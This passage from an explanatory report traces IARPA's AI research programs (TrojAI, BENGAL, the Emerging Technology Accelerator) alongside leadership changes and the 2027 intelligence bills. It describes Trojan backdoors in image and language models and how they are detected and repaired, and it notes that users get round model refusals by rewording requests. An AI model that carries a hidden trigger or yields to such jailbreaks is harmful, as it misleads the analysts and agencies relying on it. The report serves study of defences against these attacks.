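False alarms would matter more in practice than in the tests, because about half of NIST's models had Trojans. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of Trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In a NIST test, about nine out of ten flagged models would have a Trojan. If only one model in 1,000 had a Trojan, the detector would flag more than 100 clean models for every Trojan it found. An agency could use such a detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but could hardly reject a model based on that result alone.

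### Removing a Trojan

The 2022 extension added a second goal, repairing a poisoned model without ruining it. One method, Selective Amnesia, first retrains the model on randomly labeled data until it forgets both its real task and the Trojan. It then reteaches the real task with a small set of correct examples.

NIST scored repairs by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair removes by the share of the model's accuracy that remains. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

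For image classifiers, SRI built a system that compares a model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the output. It scored at least 0.94, while deleting suspicious parts of the network scored 0.52. Language models were much harder to repair. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of the sample program NIST gave teams as a template. After that repair, triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41 percent, but the repaired models scored only 25 percent on a four-choice general knowledge test, the same as guessing.

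In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, was optimistic that the work was proving "this is not an unsolvable problem." The final report, with Reese as lead author, describes large language models as a "security crisis" and says that completely removing a Trojan remains an unsolved problem. The test results support the report's view of language models, but they also show progress on smaller systems. Reese and colleagues regretted that TrojAI was ending too soon, and Muller planned a successor.

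### Marsh as director

Marsh, who had been a deputy director under Highnam, returned to IARPA from the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, where she had held several scientific posts. She has a doctorate in chemistry from Brown University and is an expert on batteries and other power sources. Earlier in her career, while working in industry, she led the team that put lithium-ion batteries on NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, according to ODNI (2019).

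ODNI's announcement referred only in general terms to "breakthrough technologies", so the programs are a better guide to Marsh's priorities. Under her, IARPA extended TrojAI to more kinds of AI and added the work on repair. AI security was still a fairly small part of IARPA's work. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, counted TrojAI and BENGAL among 12 programs in the agency's Office of Analysis in 2024, shortly after Marsh left.

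BENGAL grew out of the sudden spread of chatbots. On 31 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, IARPA asked outside experts what was known about threats to intelligence analysts who used language models. *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023) was a request for information, so it offered no funding, and it gave people three weeks to reply. The agency wanted help sorting the risks into categories. Bennet (2023) reported in *IARPA Seeks Industry Information to Develop Categorization for Large Language Model Threats* that the agency asked about both models whose code or parameters an investigator can inspect and models that can only be questioned from outside. It also wanted ways to measure how much confidence a model's answers deserve.

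IARPA published a draft description of BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) in October and the formal call for proposals on 17 November. BENGAL is a "super seedling", a short project that may lead to a full program. It allows 12 months to show that an idea works and an optional 12 months to build a demonstration.

IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023) set out four research topics. The first covered bias in a model's answers that could mislead an analyst, and ways to make models offer contrasting views of an event. Another was hallucination, in which a model makes unfounded claims. Restricting a model to statements it can trace to a trusted document reduces hallucination but also blocks reasonable inferences, which analysts need. IARPA wanted methods that would stop hallucination while still allowing those inferences.

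The third topic was protecting secrets. A user might ask a series of harmless questions whose answers together reveal something sensitive, or a model might draw sensitive information out of its user. IARPA wanted ways to recognize both, and to make a model "unlearn" particular information without harming its other abilities. It ruled out simply filtering the output. The last topic was how to judge unreliable or deliberately poisoned sources and still extract accurate information from them.

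IARPA compared the intended tools to a virus scan, and had made a somewhat similar comparison for TrojAI, which aimed to check models before use. TrojAI's teams were all tested on the same hidden models, whereas BENGAL's teams propose their own tests and an independent evaluator verifies the results. Separate tests suit BENGAL's four very different topics but will make the teams harder to compare.

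Proposals were due in February 2024, two months before Marsh left. Muller said later that year that IARPA had chosen the teams, and Hansen reported that the program had begun. However, IARPA's *BENGAL* now gives 2026 as the start of the two-year effort, which puts the research under Miller. Marsh can take credit for the request and the original design, which included bias as a topic. *BENGAL* lists only three topics and omits bias, although the word is still in the program's name. The reason for the omission is unclear.

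The first results are preliminary. Adams (2026), in *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, describes a BENGAL project led by Kathleen McKeown at Columbia University, with Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji at the University of Illinois. The researchers measure how consistent a model's answers stay as they make its output more random. Hakkani-Tur says this works better than the usual measure of uncertainty, but no current method can detect a model that stays confidently wrong at every setting. The team also found that models are more likely to agree with an earlier statement in a conversation when it is attributed to a human. It is now testing whether attributing such statements to AI agents, or rewriting the conversation as a list of facts, reduces this effect. Adams gives no figures for these findings. BENGAL also helped fund the paper *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse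 Autoencoders* (2026).

### Later careers

Dixon served as deputy director of NGA, then returned to ODNI in 2021 as principal deputy DNI, the office's second-highest post. She ranked above IARPA's director during the second half of Marsh's tenure and when Avril Haines chose Muller to succeed Marsh, who retired in April 2024. Dixon served briefly as acting DNI in January 2025, and in September 2026 she joined the board of Riverside Research, a nonprofit that does national security research.

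## Rick Muller and Russell Miller, 2024 to 2026: language models, staff cuts and faster delivery

Rick Muller succeeded Marsh in April 2024 and stayed fifteen months. He wanted IARPA's next AI security program to focus on large language models, but he left before the agency announced one. Russell Miller, director since December 2025, has overseen a push to get commercial technology to the intelligence agencies faster. Meanwhile, ODNI has shrunk to just over half its former size.

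Muller has a doctorate in chemistry from Caltech. According to IARPA's *Dr. Rick Muller* (2024), he researched computational methods for predicting how new materials, molecules and devices behave. At Sandia National Laboratories he led the quantum information science program, and he directed the Quantum Systems Accelerator, one of five research centers that the Department of Energy created under the National Quantum Initiative. This experience suited IARPA, which had funded quantum computing from the start. As director, though, he spoke in public mostly about AI.

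He also inherited a large portfolio. ODNI's *DNI Haines Welcomes Dr. Richard Muller as IARPA Director* (2024) credits the agency with 27 new research programs under Marsh. Programs usually run three to five years, so many of these would have outlasted Marsh's directorship. At a September 2024 webinar, which Perez covered for MeriTalk, Muller said he wanted to build on the existing work in computing, AI, biometrics, cybersecurity and communications. He was still developing a strategy for the next three to five years and had not published it, and ten months later he was no longer director.

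### What Muller wanted to study

At the same webinar, Muller described a problem with open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public material such as news, social media and commercial data. Agencies used to have a few sources and a good idea of how far to trust each one, but now they have an almost endless supply and little idea which parts are reliable. He was considering using AI to weigh and combine the sources, but he acknowledged that it is also hard to know how far to trust AI.

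In November he said he wanted IARPA to look at "high consequence" uses of AI, particularly where lives could be at stake, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IARPA Director*. He conceded that private spending on AI "dwarfs" anything IARPA could afford, so the agency had to find questions that mattered to intelligence work and that companies would not answer on their own in the next year or two. His examples were bias and the deliberate compromise of AI systems, the subjects of BENGAL and TrojAI. He also wanted to understand how someone might tamper with the hardware that runs AI, and he thought AI working against AI might eventually replace spies working against spies.

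With TrojAI about to end, Muller outlined its successor in spring 2025. *Rick Muller* (Edwards, 2025) quotes him asking what kinds of skewed training might give a language model "unintended consequences" and what kinds of hallucination occur. He also asked how an agency could train a model on classified data without the model revealing that data to anyone who asked "nicely".

The last question is hard because agencies normally give each person access only to certain documents, while a language model mixes everything it learns into a single set of weights, with no separate file to lock. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but users often get around this by rewording the request, which is known as jailbreaking. Under BENGAL, IARPA had already sought ways to make a model "unlearn" sensitive information. Muller's version is more demanding because the model would have to keep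 the information and use it only for people cleared to see it.

IARPA does not appear to have launched this program. None of the five AI programs it released in April 2026 is about the security of language models. Some of the research may still happen under BENGAL, which covers hallucination and the protection of secrets. The clearest loss is the study of skewed training, since IARPA's current description of BENGAL no longer lists bias as a topic.

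### Muller's move to IonQ

IonQ announced on 21 July 2025 that it had hired Muller as vice president of quantum systems, to lead the team developing its quantum computers. He had spent much of his career before IARPA in quantum computing, and IonQ found him through a national search run by a recruiting firm. The company aims to build machines with 2 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2030. In the announcement, Muller said the job was an opportunity to help scale up technology that could solve problems in science, security and industry.

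He has since moved to IonQ Federal, the part of the company that deals with the government. The Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Rick Muller* lists him as senior vice president and technical lead there, working to make it easier for agencies to adopt quantum technology.

### Miller's appointment and aims

Much less is public about Miller than about any of his predecessors. IARPA says only that he came "from a career in public service". His official biography lists no earlier employer, degree or field of research, although the same page lists the universities, previous posts and programs of his deputy, Jack Cooper. Miller may have held jobs that the government does not discuss, but nothing in the biography confirms this. It is therefore hard to tell whether he came to IARPA as a researcher, a manager or a user of its technology.

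Miller is leading IARPA's transition within ODNI 2.0, the reorganization begun under Gabbard. He wants to remove barriers that slow the delivery of new tools and to make IARPA "the authority" on the advanced technology that the intelligence agencies need. This would be a wider role than running research programs, and a sensitive one, since House members objected in 2007 that ODNI was taking research money away from the individual agencies.

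IARPA's listed priorities under Miller include advanced sensing and processing, "applied SI", microelectronics, commercial space and open-source intelligence. IARPA does not explain what SI stands for. Unless it means AI, AI is not on the list, although all five programs released in April 2026 depend on it.

Cooper, who had been acting deputy director since July 2025, got the post permanently in August 2026. At NGA, he had merged scattered work on algorithms into larger efforts and increased the number that reached operational use, so his experience fits the emphasis on delivery. Both of IARPA's research offices, Analysis and Collection, still have acting directors.

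### The Emerging Technology Accelerator

IARPA first presented its new approach on 7 January 2026, at an industry day in Rockville, Maryland, where it introduced five AI programs. Aaron Lukas, the principal deputy DNI, opened the event. More than 550 people from government, companies and universities registered, according to IARPA (2026).

IARPA released them on 29 April under a framework called the Emerging Technology Accelerator. The announcement (IARPA, 2026) presents the framework as part of President Trump's and Gabbard's plan to deliver technology to the agencies faster. In it, Miller says he wants IARPA to be "the front door for the [intelligence community's] emerging technology requirements". *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes what each program is meant to produce.

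| Program | What the teams must build |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | An AI assistant for designing electrical circuits, which reads schematics and datasheets and helps engineers choose components |
| COSMIC | Models of places that combine commercial satellite data with public location data and change over time, plus an AI agent that uses them to answer intelligence questions |
| DECIPHER | A system that detects slang, jargon and coded language, defines it from context and tracks how its meaning changes |
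| LocUS | Tools that work out where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images, even when the file contains no location data |
| MOVES | Video analysis that helps assess neurological conditions from a distance |

Three of the five deal with open sources or commercial data, which Muller had also talked about. LocUS could help with his question about trust, for instance by showing that someone did not film a video where they claimed. But none of the programs is designed to measure how reliable a source is in general.

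Miller released these programs but probably did not start them. He arrived in December, and IARPA presented all five to industry in the first week of January, so program managers must have been working on them during the vacancy, or even under Muller. The decision to favor faster delivery also came from above him, as the announcement shows.

The contracts are "prototype other transaction agreements", which fall outside most of the ordinary federal procurement rules and so give the agency and the company more freedom to negotiate terms such as payment and ownership of the results. Smith reports that IARPA expects the agreements to speed up awards, let teams improve a prototype in stages and attract companies that do not usually work for the government.

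To qualify, a project must satisfy at least one of three conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently held the kind of large defense contract that comes with full federal cost-accounting rules.
- Every significant participant outside the federal government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor.
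- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.

An established defense company can meet the first condition fairly easily by giving a startup or a nonprofit laboratory a significant share of the work, so the rules do not by themselves move money away from the usual contractors.

IARPA's announcement gives no length or budget for any of the programs. It also does not mention parallel teams or independent testing, so it is unclear how much of the usual tournament format remains.

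### The Solutions Marketplace

In July 2026 the agency also launched a channel for technology that companies have already developed. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) describes a digital platform that connects companies with intelligence agencies. Companies could enter it from 1 August. Cooper said that IARPA "had to create a new, streamlined pathway" to match private innovation with the agencies' needs.

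*How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) explains how the marketplace works. Companies can submit a product at any time until 31 July 2027, and IARPA collects the submissions every month. Products that pass a review become "ready to award". An agency can then browse them and move toward a contract without a new competition, and one submission can lead to contracts with several agencies. The Applied Research Institute developed the method, which the Air Force's Platform One also uses.

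The Marketplace focuses especially on cybersecurity and AI security, so it may take up some of Muller's questions in a different form. His program would have paid researchers to find out how language models fail, while the Marketplace looks for companies that already have something to offer.

### Is faster better?

The first argument for the change is the pace of AI. TrojAI reached large language models only in 2024, five years after its call for proposals. IARPA first asked about the models' risks in 2023, but it now dates the start of BENGAL's research to 2026. Language models changed greatly in those years, so a program designed for one generation could easily deliver its results after another had replaced it.

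Delivery is also an old weakness, which the House intelligence committee pointed out before IARPA opened. Lukas argues that the new programs will move emerging technology into successful use. If agencies can buy directly from a list of reviewed products, fewer useful tools should fail to get from the laboratory to analysts.

So far, the Accelerator has not been obviously faster at the stage where its dates are public. Exactly sixteen weeks passed between its industry day and the release of its programs. For BENGAL, IARPA took just under sixteen weeks from its first request for information to the formal call. Any time saved has to come later, in signing the agreements and building the prototypes.

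Public criticism of the new approach is scarce, but IARPA's earlier leaders made arguments that count against it. Nixon wanted a separate agency to protect long-term research from immediate demands. Lukas praises the five programs because they apply directly to the agencies' needs. Selecting more research on that basis makes IARPA more exposed to the immediate demands it was supposed to escape. Porter saw near-term technology as the job of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment firm, and the Marketplace brings IARPA much closer to that role.

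Muller's test, whether the market would answer the question anyway, gives mixed results for the five programs. ARCADE does worst because chipmakers and design-software companies have their own strong reasons to build a circuit-design assistant. LocUS does better because few commercial customers need to know where a stranger filmed a video. DECIPHER falls in between because social media companies also try to keep up with coded language.

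Relying on products that companies have already built carries a further risk. Even some TrojAI detectors with perfect scores did badly against less reliable triggers, and a company's demonstration would be unlikely to reveal that kind of weakness. The risk depends largely on how thoroughly IARPA tests a product before calling it "ready to award", and whether buyers can see the results.

The Accelerator makes the most sense as an addition to long-term research, for tasks where commercial AI is already nearly good enough. It would be a poor replacement for programs such as ACE or TrojAI, which studied questions that no company was going to answer. IARPA still runs some long-term programs, including BENGAL, but its budget is classified, so outsiders cannot see how it divides its money between them and the Accelerator.

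### Cuts at ODNI

ODNI had about 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025. By the time Gabbard left in mid-June 2026, it had about 1,300, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. The exact figures are classified. The roughly 200 departures in the headline include some from Gabbard's last weeks, so they partly overlap with the drop to 1,300.

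Trump had first announced Lukas as Gabbard's interim replacement, but in early June he chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator with no national security experience. Trump said he wanted Pulte to start cutting some staff. Pulte became acting DNI on 19 June and announced a third round of staff reductions on 10 July. Some people lost their jobs, but ODNI sent a larger number back to the CIA and other agencies that had lent them.

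The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, lost about 20 people in the cuts, including the senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Officials said the National Counterterrorism Center had not been affected much. Neither Pulte nor the White House gave details of the recent cuts, and it is unclear whether IARPA lost anyone. The acting heads of its research offices are weak evidence of cuts, because at least one of the posts became vacant when Cooper, who ran the Office of Analysis, became acting deputy director.

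The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as DNI in late July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). Shortly before the confirmation, Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who had worked on intelligence programs in Trump's White House, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that neither Clayton nor the administration had described a vision for ODNI "other than it should be smaller". Clayton's plans for IARPA are also unclear. But the agency's leadership page, which includes Cooper's August promotion, still describes Miller as leading the transition within ODNI 2.0, so the reorganization seems to have continued after Gabbard left.

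### The 2027 intelligence bills

The Senate intelligence committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require IARPA's director to begin two "research campaigns" on AI within 90 days of the bill becoming law, if Congress provides the money.

One would study how the intelligence agencies' own use of AI might contribute to accidental escalation with another country. IARPA would have to identify risky scenarios, such as an AI system that misclassifies a satellite image, fails to tell civilians from authorized targets, or gives an answer when there is no time to check it. It would then simulate some of them to see where people are most likely to miscalculate, and look for ways to reduce the danger.

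The other campaign would study what happens when an adversary's AI system interacts directly with the agencies' systems. The bill suggests testing the most advanced AI models in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment. IARPA would look for weaknesses that could arise as foreign AI improves, criminals gain access to commercial tools that find security flaws, and AI systems interact directly with each other during an attack. This resembles the contest between AIs that Muller had predicted, and it would return IARPA to the kind of AI security research he wanted.

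IARPA would have to brief Congress on each campaign within 180 days of the bill becoming law, or within 30 days of finishing the research if that came sooner. If it used the full 90 days to get started, it would have only about three months left before the briefing. That is long enough for simulations and expert reviews, but much too short for a normal IARPA program, which involves competing teams and repeated testing.

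The same bill would abolish several parts of ODNI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) does not list IARPA among them, but it does list the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, which Congress created to help agencies find useful commercial technology. Closing that unit would remove one competitor to Miller's "front door".

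The bill would also bar people with security clearances from betting in prediction markets on matters about which they have nonpublic information, and the ban would last for two years after they leave. The committee's report makes an exception for authorized intelligence activities, so agencies could probably still run internal markets like the one in Goldstein's study.

The House version, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced on 9 July. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved it on 20 July and emphasized the global race in AI. According to Executive Gov, the bill would greatly increase funding for access to the most advanced AI models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It is unclear whether the bill gives IARPA any new duties.

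The Senate committee had approved its bill on 20 May by 14 votes to 3, and published its report on 5 August. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but it is unclear whether either bill had advanced further by December 2026. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act as part of that year's defense bill, so the provisions for the two research campaigns could still become law that way, or negotiators from the two chambers could drop them.
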